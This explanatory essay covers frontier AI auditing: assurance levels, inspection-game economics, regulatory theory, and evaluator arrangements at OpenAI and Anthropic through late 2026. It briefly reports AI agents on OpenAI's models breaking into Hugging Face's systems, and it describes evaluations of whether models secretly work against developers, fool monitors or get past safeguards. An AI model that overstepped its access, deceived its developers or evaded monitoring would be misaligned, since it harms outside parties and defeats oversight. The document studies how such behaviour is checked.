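# Why Frontier AI Developers Accept or Resist Mandatory Audits

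## What an audit asks of a developer, and the incentives on each side

In an audit of an AI company, an outside party checks the company's claims, systems and practices against a standard, using information that the public does not have. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Laws usually define them by their revenue and the computing power they use for training. These companies test their own models and publish some of the results, but outsiders mostly have to take a company's word on whether its tests were sound and whether it followed its own safety policy.

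Developers have responded to the idea of mandatory audits with everything from public support to lobbying against particular bills. People and companies in other fields faced similar demands long before AI developers did. Athletes give urine samples, listed companies open their books to accountants, factories pay for pollution checks, and chemical plants admit international inspectors. Some comply willingly, and others comply because refusing would shut them out of a competition or a market.

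### Audits, evaluations and sanctions

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal for auditing AI. It defines auditing as using "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Verification means checking whether one specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in a training run. The paper uses "evaluation" for any measurement or analysis of a model, a system or the organisation behind it.

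Elsewhere in the field, "evaluation" usually means something narrower, a test of what a model can do or tends to do. The narrower meaning is worth keeping because developers can offer such tests without offering an audit. A company can let outsiders probe a model for weeks without ever showing them a record of how it decided to release that model. Brundage and colleagues also argue that testing one model is not enough because developers run many models at once, and a well-behaved public product may exist alongside a riskier internal tool with broader permissions.

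The auditor also must not depend on the party it audits, financially or otherwise, a requirement called auditor independence. According to Brundage and colleagues, AI evaluators at the end of 2025 depended on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

An audit requires a developer to agree to it, let the auditor see what matters, and fix the faults the auditor finds. A developer can do one of these without doing the next. It can sign a contract with an auditor and then supply only a summary of its safety records, or it can open every file and leave the faults in place.

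Access is the audit requirement that most often needs negotiation. Managed access is inspection under rules that let the inspected party protect its secrets while still answering the inspector's question. Lawyers use something similar in mergers, where a "clean team" reads a target company's confidential files and takes no part in the decisions those files could distort. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, have tried a technical version, using software that lets each side of an evaluation keep its material hidden from the other, though only on small systems outside production. Another arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company for weeks or months with access to internal systems and staff, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear plants.

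A sanction is a penalty for refusing, obstructing or failing an audit, such as a fine, exclusion from a market or competition, or liability in court. In cooperative compliance, a company meets the requirement because of persuasion, shared aims or concern for its reputation, and nobody applies a penalty. A condition of entry, which requires companies to accept inspection before they can compete, list shares or sell, falls somewhere between the two. The company consents freely, but it loses its place in the market if it refuses.

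### Four levels of assurance

How much a developer has to give up depends on how sure the auditor needs to be. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower two, an auditor can catch mistakes and carelessness but has to assume that the company is not deceiving it. The upper two are for readers who do not accept that assumption.

| Level | Length | Main access | What can still escape the auditor | Estimated cost | Feasible (as of January 2026) |
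|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system; some internal documents; key staff | Any intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial view of model internals; logs; records of computing use; interviews across departments | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
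| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; right to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; several audit teams; unannounced inspections | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They stress that their cost estimates are rough, and their dates for the higher levels assume large investments soon. They also advocate auditing, and several of them work at organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research. Their advocacy and affiliations matter more for judging their account of the benefits than for judging their definitions.

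### What a developer stands to lose and to gain

A million-dollar audit fee is small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. Delay is a bigger concern, because a rival may launch first if a developer holds back a release for an audit of several weeks. Answering the auditor's questions also takes up the time of engineers who would otherwise be preparing the next model.

Audits can also expose a developer's secrets. A deep audit may involve access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), training data and security documents. An auditor may also serve several competitors and carry knowledge between them, even unintentionally. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) describes a general trade-off in which secrecy gives the most security and the least outside oversight, while full disclosure invites scrutiny but risks exposing proprietary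 technology. Audits ease this conflict because an auditor can review confidential material on the public's behalf, but the company still has to trust the auditor.

An audit can help or hurt a developer in court. Brundage and colleagues list legal evidence as a benefit, since a company that passed a recognised audit can show that it took reasonable care before any harm occurred. But a report that lists unrepaired faults would help a plaintiff just as much. An adverse finding can also hurt the company without a lawsuit, by frightening customers or lowering its share price.

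An audit may also benefit a developer by finding a fault before it causes an expensive incident. Large customers, government buyers and investors may trust an audited developer more, and insurers may offer it better terms. These gains are plausible but vary by developer. A developer that sells little to businesses has few customers to reassure, and Brundage and colleagues name Safe Superintelligence Inc. as a company that does not prioritize external deployment.

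A careful developer that is alone in paying for voluntary audits carries a cost that its competitors avoid. A mandate removes this disadvantage by binding them as well. Some proposals add a liability shield, a legal limit on what injured parties can claim from a developer that has submitted to audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad shield in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. A company may also accept a mild rule now in the hope of avoiding a harsher one later, for instance after a serious accident. An industry's early practices often shape what the law can later require of it, so a developer has reason to help form them.

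### When a violation pays

Suppose that a developer can gain an amount *g* by breaking a rule, for example by skipping a month of required safety tests. Let *p* be the probability that someone detects the violation and *P* the whole penalty that follows detection. A developer that cares only about money complies if

*g* < *p* × *P*.

In 1968, the economist Gary Becker put the offender's calculation at the centre of the study of law enforcement. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) summarises his view of the offender as someone who weighs the gain from misconduct against the probability of detection and the severity of punishment. If misconduct would gain an offender $10 million and has a one in ten chance of being detected, the penalty has to exceed $100 million to deter it.

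The penalty includes more than a fine. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) considers the legal duty to remove the influence of certain data from a trained model. An operator that fails the audit pays a fine and also loses some of the model's performance, because it must carry out the removal it had avoided. Detection also removes the gain in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), which models an AI agent that gains only if its non-compliant proposal gets through and suffers a loss *F* if an auditor catches it. The full penalty is then the forgone gain *g* plus *F*. Compliance is at least as good for the agent as non-compliance when *p*(*g* + *F*) is at least *g*, ignoring any difference in the cost of preparing honest and dishonest reports.

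### The inspection game

In the deterrence condition, *p* is fixed, but in reality an inspector chooses how often to inspect, and each inspection costs money. The inspection game adds the inspector as a second player. Let *c* be the cost of an inspection and *L* the loss to the inspector, or to the public it serves, from an undetected violation. In the simplest version, an inspection always finds any violation and prevents the loss.

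| | Inspector inspects | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | Developer 0; inspector −*c* | Developer 0; inspector 0 |
| Developer violates | Developer −*F*; inspector −*c* | Developer *g*; inspector −*L* |

A developer that expects an inspection complies, but an inspector that expects compliance saves its money and doesn't inspect. Once the developer expects no inspection, it violates the rules, which gives the inspector a reason to inspect again. As long as the inspector would rather pay for an inspection than let a violation go undetected, no fixed pair of choices is stable. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each side chooses unpredictably. Across many firms and years, those choices produce a rate of inspection and a rate of violation.

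The inspection rate has to leave the developer with nothing to gain on average from violating. A violator receives *g* with probability 1 − *p* and loses *F* with probability *p*, so

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pF* = 0, which gives *p* = *g*/(*g* + *F*).

With *g* = 10, the inspector inspects 50% of the time when *F* = 10 and 10% of the time when *F* = 90.

The violation rate, *v*, is the rate at which the inspector is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. An inspection costs *c* whether or not the developer has committed a violation. Not inspecting leads to a loss of *L* if there was a violation and nothing otherwise, or *vL* on average. The two are equal when *c* = *vL*, so *v* = *c*/*L*. If an audit costs $1 million and an undetected violation does $20 million of harm, the violation rate is 5%.

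The equilibrium violation rate, *c*/*L*, does not depend on the fine. If *F* rises from 10 to 90 while the inspector still inspects half the time, a violation loses the developer 40 on average, so it stops violating. The inspector is then paying for inspections that find nothing, and cuts back. Once the inspection rate falls to 10%, the developer breaks even on violating again, and violations rise back to 5%, the rate at which an inspection is just worth its cost. The larger fine therefore reduces inspections without increasing compliance. The inspector also misses nine in ten violations, up from half before the change.

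The political scientist George Tsebelis published this argument in 1989 as a challenge to Becker. According to Spengler, Becker had shown that a maximum penalty with minimum detection effort deters best, and Tsebelis replied that this holds only when the chance of detection does not depend on what offenders do. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, states the general logic that when two parties try to outsmart each other, each one's incentives change only the other's behaviour.

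### How far the result holds

The result depends on several assumptions, and changing some of them makes fines matter again. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice, and the inspector cannot commit to a strategy in advance. The inspector weighs its own costs and benefits and receives none of the fine. Each side knows the other's payoffs and reasons perfectly about them. The two sides interact only once, a violation is all or nothing, and an inspection always detects it.

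Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in their survey *Inspection games*, discuss an inspector who can commit to an announced strategy, which they call leadership. With *g* and *F* both at 10, an inspector who credibly promises to inspect 51% of the time makes compliance the developer's best choice, and violations drop to zero. With *F* at 90, a promise of 11% is enough. When the inspector can commit, then, a heavy fine saves money on inspections without reducing compliance. *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime. Another Surprising Result from the Inspection Game* also analyses an inspector who moves first, but still finds counterintuitive effects.

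A law that requires an audit every year is a commitment of this kind. It sets how often audits happen but leaves open how thorough they must be. An auditor that has found nothing for five years has the same reason to shorten the audit as the inspector in the game had to stay at home.

The result also changes if the inspector collects the fine. Catching a violator is then worth *L* + *F* to the inspector, and the violation rate becomes *c*/(*L* + *F*). With *c* = 1 and *L* = 20, raising the fine from 10 to 90 cuts violations from about 3.3% to 0.9%. Violations rise if the inspector instead loses something by auditing an innocent party. Agarwal and colleagues include such a loss in a game between two AI models, one that solves problems and one that audits the answers. In the terms used here, with a loss of 5 for each needless audit, their formula raises the violation rate from 5% to 24%. Auditors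 who fear a lawsuit from a company they have wrongly accused are in a similar position. Agarwal and colleagues add that their mixed equilibrium is generally not stable, so players who learn gradually may not settle on it.

Laboratory evidence only partly supports the strict result. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, examined it because many field studies had failed to find that higher punishment reduces crime, which the inspection game would explain. Yet Rauhut and Junker (2009) ran two laboratory experiments and reached the conclusion in their title, *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, also found in an experiment that fines reduced non-compliance, though in a version of the game where standard theory predicts deterrence. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does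 Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt Tsebelis's payoffs from empirical studies of criminal justice and concluded that severity may affect offending. Even so, a large fine may fail to deter violations if the inspector lacks the money or a duty to inspect.

For AI, the most doubtful assumption is that an inspection finds every violation. Let *d* be the probability that an inspection finds a given violation. The developer then breaks even when *p* × *d* = *g*/(*g* + *F*). With *g* and *F* both at 10 and *d* at one half, the inspector would have to inspect every time to deter the developer. If *d* falls to one quarter, no rate of inspection deters the developer until the fine reaches 30. At AAL-1, where the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, *d* for a deliberately hidden violation is close to zero, which is too low for any fine to make up for.

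A developer can also lower *d* by withholding records. If the fine is 90 for a discovered violation but 5 for refusing to open the files, a developer with something to hide will refuse. Sanctions for obstruction therefore need to be about as heavy as sanctions for the violation it could hide. In financial auditing, the auditor draws an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditing to copy this practice.

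### Why a good firm might volunteer

A developer with a good record may want an audit, although the discussion so far has assumed that developers would rather avoid one. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately worked out how strong that incentive can be.

Suppose three firms sell products worth 90, 60 and 30 to a buyer who cannot tell them apart. Without audits, the buyer pays the average, 60, for any of them. If an honest audit becomes available for free, the best firm takes it and earns 90. The buyer then offers the other two firms 45, the average value of their products, so the middle firm also volunteers for an audit to prove that its product is worth 60. Only the worst firm remains unaudited, so the buyer can infer that its product is worth 30 and pays that, just as it would after an audit.

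If this worked for AI safety, governments would hardly need to require audits. They would only have to make sure that auditors told the truth and that everyone could see which developers had refused an audit.

Cost is the first thing that stops the process. If an audit costs 20, the best firm still gains from it, since 90 − 20 is 70. The middle firm would end up with 40 after an audit but gets 45 by staying silent, so it stays silent, and outsiders can't tell it apart from the worst firm. If an audit costs 50, even the best firm stays silent. The cost includes the auditor's fee and any losses from delay and exposed secrets.

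Buyers must also be able to interpret the result. If a firm can choose a lenient auditor and advertise the outcome in the same words as a firm that passed a strict audit, buyers learn nothing from the word "audited", and the price moves back toward the average. Brundage and colleagues report that third-party assessments of AI mostly run under private contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that published accounts often omit the methods. Their assurance levels are meant partly to give buyers a basis for comparison.

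Legal exposure can also make it safer for a developer not to look for problems. Unlike the three firms in the example, which know their own quality, a developer often does not know what an auditor will find, and it may have to disclose a written finding in a lawsuit. A buyer then cannot tell whether a silent firm is hiding bad news or never looked for any, so silence is much weaker evidence of bad news.

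A more basic limit is that the process reveals only the information buyers will pay for. A customer who wants a reliable coding assistant may care little whether the same model could help a stranger plan a cyberattack. When the harm falls on people outside the transaction, firms can compete honestly on quality and still have no reason to prove that their models are safe.

### Persuasion with penalties in reserve

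Some firms will cooperate without any threat and others will not, and a regulator may be unable to tell them apart. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite built a theory of enforcement around this difficulty in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They argued that companies act from mixed motives. Many managers obey the law because they think it is right or value their good name, and a regulator that starts with punishment can turn them into opponents who fight every request. But a regulator that only persuades invites calculating firms to take advantage of it.

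Ayres and Braithwaite's solution was a pyramid of responses. At the base, where most contacts take place, the regulator advises and persuades. If that fails, it sends a warning, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one, then suspends the company's licence, and finally revokes it. The regulator moves up only when a firm resists, and moves back down when the firm fixes the fault. Ayres and Braithwaite held that the milder steps work because the regulator can impose severe ones, and that a regulator with a severe sanction in reserve will seldom need to use it.

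The threat of stricter regulation can deter violations without large fines. Suppose a violation gains a developer 10 and the regulator has an even chance of finding it. If discovery moves the developer to a stricter regime that costs it 6 a year for five years, the expected loss is half of 30, or 15, which is more than the gain even without a fine. A firm that expects to deal with the same regulator for many years therefore has a reason to protect its lighter treatment.

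The theory depends on repeated dealings between regulator and company, which is its weak point when applied to AI. A regulator that forgives a first offence assumes that the offence will be survivable, but the people who most want audits of frontier models worry about single events with very large consequences. Models also change within months, so a regulator that needs a year for each step of the pyramid will still be writing warnings about a system the company has already replaced. The threat of closure at the top of the pyramid must also be believable. A government that depends on a developer for defence or economic growth may find it hard to make that threat, and the developer will know it.

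### Raising rivals' costs

A developer may also support mandatory audits for reasons that have little to do with safety. Steven Salop and David Scheffman described the general mechanism in a short 1983 article, *Raising Rivals' Costs*. A company can profit from a measure that raises its own production costs if the measure hurts its competitors more, because they then produce less or charge more, and the market price rises. This strategy can be profitable from the start, unlike selling at a loss to drive a rival out.

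Mandatory audits can favor large developers over smaller competitors because an audit has a large fixed cost. An AAL-2 audit at $1 million costs 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion and 2% for one that brings in $50 million. A developer that already keeps detailed safety records and employs people to deal with outside assessors has a further advantage, because a mandate forces its competitors to spend money on the same things.

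This motive is hard to distinguish from a better one. A developer that takes expensive precautions has a fair complaint against rivals that skip them, and it too will ask for a rule that binds everyone. Both kinds of company will say they want a level playing field, so the details of their proposals are better evidence of their motives. A company that wants to burden small rivals should favour rules that apply to every developer and copy its existing practice. If it instead backs a threshold that exempts small firms, along with audits deeper than those it already undergoes, most of the cost falls on itself and its largest competitors, and there is less reason to suspect that motive. A small company with nothing to hide may still oppose a mandate because it cannot afford the auditor.

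## Voluntary outside evaluation at the AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Frontier developers invited outsiders to test their models before any law required it. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. One was to have both their own staff and outside experts test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Others concerned sharing information about risks and guarding model weights. Nine more companies signed over the following year. The White House set no penalty for breaking the commitments and no procedure for checking whether companies kept them.

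In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies' public disclosures against their own detailed rubric for the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for model weight security was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores depend as much on what companies disclose as on what they do. A company that protects its model weights well but publishes nothing about it gets a zero, the same as one that leaves them exposed, so outsiders cannot tell a broken commitment from one kept without disclosure. Companies also have some reason not to describe their security measures. Wang and colleagues concluded that companies should disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

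### Early tests on the companies' terms

Governments did some of the first outside testing. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes how the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI had already signed voluntary testing agreements with the American institute. The model completed 90% of the cyber tasks at non-expert level and 36% at apprentice level, and when the testers tried to get around its safeguards, it gave answers that the safeguards should have prevented. Anthropic welcomed the exercise. The institutes evaluated the model but did not examine Anthropic's decisions about it.

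Private assessors worked under contracts, and OpenAI published excerpts from some of them in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Assessors had to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. Confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own work product and the terms of the agreement. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it pointed to several critical-risk assessments published after such a review. But the contracts gave OpenAI more power than those purposes require. An assessor had no right to publish an unwelcome finding about an unreleased model without OpenAI's approval, and both parties knew this while the assessor was writing.

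OpenAI also offered to compensate all its assessors, with money or free use of its models, and some declined. It never made compensation depend on the result.

The same document describes one of the clearer examples of a developer correcting its work after outside review. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI trained a version of it to be as dangerous as possible to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders had the resources to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise the method instead, and they spent several weeks reading results and making recommendations. OpenAI changed the final procedure, published a record of the recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. However, the reviewers were improving a test that OpenAI already wanted to run, and nobody was asking it to cancel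 a product.

### METR's reviews in early 2026

By 2026 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had the widest access of any outside assessor. In February it began a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and in May it published the results as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wanted to assess the risk that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, would act against the interests of the developers using them. Each company gave METR access to the most capable models it was using internally, including their raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers.

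METR's evaluation of four companies went further than testing a product before its release, because it covered the internal models that Brundage and colleagues had warned about. METR said the companies had made no redactions important to its conclusions except those marked in the report. Because the four competitors took part together, none of them faced the drawbacks of openness alone.

METR also carried out varied reviews of individual companies. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In May METR published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. After reading the argument and additional non-public material, METR concluded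 that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Anthropic had invited METR to do the review that led to this verdict, and it later gave METR more access, which suggests it wanted more than praise. The verdict did Anthropic little harm, though, because METR was disputing the quality of an argument and had no power to delay a model.

### The investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI let researchers from METR and from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigate what the agents had done. According to Reuters, the researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and told OpenAI, which supplied more complete transcripts only on the last visit, so an investigation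 that ended on schedule would have relied on incomplete records.

The researchers also had more material than they could read. Mother Jones reports that a team of three had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results often lacked key details or were wrong and overconfident. More access would not have solved this problem, because an inspector with every file and six days to read them may still overlook an important one.

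OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood said they had also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, and that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually provided. But according to Reuters, they also disclosed that worry about deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had affected their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

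The researchers deserve credit for admitting this, and their admission exposes a weakness of voluntary access. In the inspection game, the inspector can punish the company. Here the company had the more effective penalty, because OpenAI or any other developer could decline to invite investigators next time. OpenAI did not need to threaten this, since the researchers could foresee it. They also had a good reason to care, because they could not protect anyone if they were not invited. Readers know that this concern pushed the researchers towards gentler wording, but not how far. If a law required an investigation after every serious incident, investigators would not need the company to agree to one, although they might still fear that it would choose someone else to do it.

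### Promises in September

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. As a first step, he proposed placing independent evaluators inside the companies. According to Reuters, he said the evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge the same day and promised evaluators "employee-like access". Days later OpenAI added that the evaluators should have editorial independence.

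OpenAI then published a description of the work it wanted assessors to do, and Constantin (2026) summarises it in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. OpenAI defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, and a safety case as a structured argument that uses such claims to explain why the company is managing the risks of an activity adequately. Assessors would examine whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards models for deception. They would also attack the model's safeguards with partial knowledge of how those safeguards work. OpenAI wrote that assessors should be able to challenge its assumptions and reach their own conclusions.

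The document gives developers time to fix a fault before an assessor publishes it, and lets them request redactions. Software companies have long had a similar arrangement with security researchers, because publicizing an unfixed vulnerability helps attackers. A delay does less to protect the public when the finding concerns the company's conduct. If an assessor discovers that staff ignored a safety rule, outsiders cannot exploit that information, so the delay mainly gives the company time to prepare its response.

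At the end of the month, President Donald Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the companies as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The one-page accord includes independent evaluation as one of its four safety measures. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It does not specify how evaluators should work, who should choose them or what they may publish, so a company could satisfy it with almost any outside review.

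In a public letter, evaluators asked for independent control over findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research. The request for protection from retaliation fits the experience of METR and Redwood, which had shown that evaluators take into account that they might displease a company, even when it has not threatened them.

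### The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic published its terms for independent evaluators on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff may share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists customer data, material under lawyer–client privilege and details of model architecture as exceptions.

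Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories the two defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it does not reveal the redacted content.

METR is so far the only evaluator with these terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, and those in the top tier also have employee-level access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's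 rights after that review. Anthropic's partnership with its third evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, is at an early stage and gives Faculty more limited rights.

It is reasonable to base such a system on trust that grows over time, since a new evaluator may misread unfamiliar systems or handle secrets carelessly. But Anthropic alone decides who moves up, which gives evaluators hoping to move up a motive to avoid offending the company.

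OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November and announced them in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, is sending a team of six for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended. Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, is helping OpenAI monitor and debug training.

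| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | A separate question for each assessor, mainly about the models and their monitoring |
| Access to staff | Staff may talk to METR as to a colleague, outside the closed categories | Apollo and Transluce depend on staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Access to systems | Internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, data and records; no internal Slack messages, according to a critic |
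| Publication | No veto for Anthropic | Two reports from Apollo; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance; METR may dispute a redaction in public | Confidential information, even if it supports a conclusion; Apollo may explain the effect |

OpenAI's assessors have some freedom within their assignments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms under which METR sets its own priorities for the training run it is studying and can test versions of the model from different points in training. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI cannot have a finding redacted merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo will also publish the questions it could not assess.

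The terms for conversations with staff are tighter. Apollo may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information, which OpenAI calls attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently. Some check is sensible because employees make mistakes and casual remarks are poor evidence. But when an employee's word is the only evidence for an awkward fact, this check lets OpenAI decide whether Apollo can publish it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

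Readers can infer less from a refused attestation than a buyer can from the silence of a firm that knows its own quality. OpenAI might be hiding a fault or protecting a legitimate secret, or the employee might have been wrong, and outsiders cannot tell which.

Who selects the staff an assessor interviews matters more than how many are selected. Suppose that 4 people in a department of 40 know about a problem, and that an assessor may speak to 10. If the 10 are chosen at random, there is a 70% chance that at least one of them knows. If the company chooses them and wants to hide the problem, the chance can be zero. OpenAI lets assessors ask for people who are not on its list, but an assessor has to know whom to ask for. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an unapproved employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI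 before having a substantive conversation with them. An employee who wants to report misconduct in confidence is unlikely to accept that condition.

Apollo had four months and access to selected records, which comes closest to AAL-2 on Brundage and colleagues' scale. An audit at that level can miss sophisticated fraud. It may be enough for Apollo's question, which concerns deception by the models, but it would be too little for an auditor who suspected the company.

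### Money and other forms of dependence

Anthropic requires independent evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial requirement most clearly. It accepts no payment for risk assessments, and donors committed around $71 million to it in the six months before August 2026. It does accept free model access and tokens (the units in which companies measure and bill model use) for its evaluations, research and engineering.

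ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in expanding evaluation capacity. Accenture is large enough to survive the loss of any one client, which protects its independence. But it also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it shares Anthropic's interest in customers who trust AI. The partnership is not exclusive, and Accenture plans to evaluate other developers too.

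Among OpenAI's four assessors, Goodfire's independence is the hardest to judge. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks much like contract work, since it helps OpenAI's researchers improve their models and reports mainly to them. OpenAI's protocol for all four assessors covers disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which are waiting periods before someone moves between roles that could conflict.

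An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies still needs their goodwill if its reputation and research depend on seeing unreleased models. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Removing this dependence would require a right of access that the companies cannot withdraw, since public funding and a rule against holding shares would address only financial ties.

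### What the companies call secrets

Anthropic withholds some information because it could help malicious actors, and other information, such as details of training and computing power, because it is commercially sensitive. The confidentiality terms in OpenAI's earlier contracts were broader and covered any information about its business, technology or research that an assessor obtained during the work. Companies in most industries impose similar terms on suppliers, but in AI the information a rival would most like to have is often what an evaluator needs.

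For about 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the development of AI. It then published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* gives the main estimate, which is that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR believed that help from AI explained much of the difference. Evaluators need to know what is driving this process to judge how soon it might become dangerous, but a competitor that learned the same thing would know how to speed up its own research.

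Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know METR's conclusions and roughly what evidence is missing, but they cannot check whether that evidence supports the conclusions. The redactions are more serious because METR warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another reader might well have reached a different conclusion.

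Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would also have given others a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about. The second argument is serious and would apply even to a company with no interest in profit. But both arguments lead to the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell which one motivated them. The second argument also justifies secrecy only towards competitors and the public. A government body or a second evaluator bound by the same rules could read the full evidence without giving anyone a roadmap.

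METR criticised Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had compared a private version of the August risk report with the public one and found that the public version understated how much research was speeding up. Anthropic was then preparing to go public, so it had more than usual to lose from an unflattering report. McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised an analysis by Anthropic and new safety measures within weeks.

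McCandlish described this assessment as separate from the embedded evaluations, but it still shows how much a company can remove while letting its reviewer publish an unfavourable conclusion.

### The dispute over editorial control

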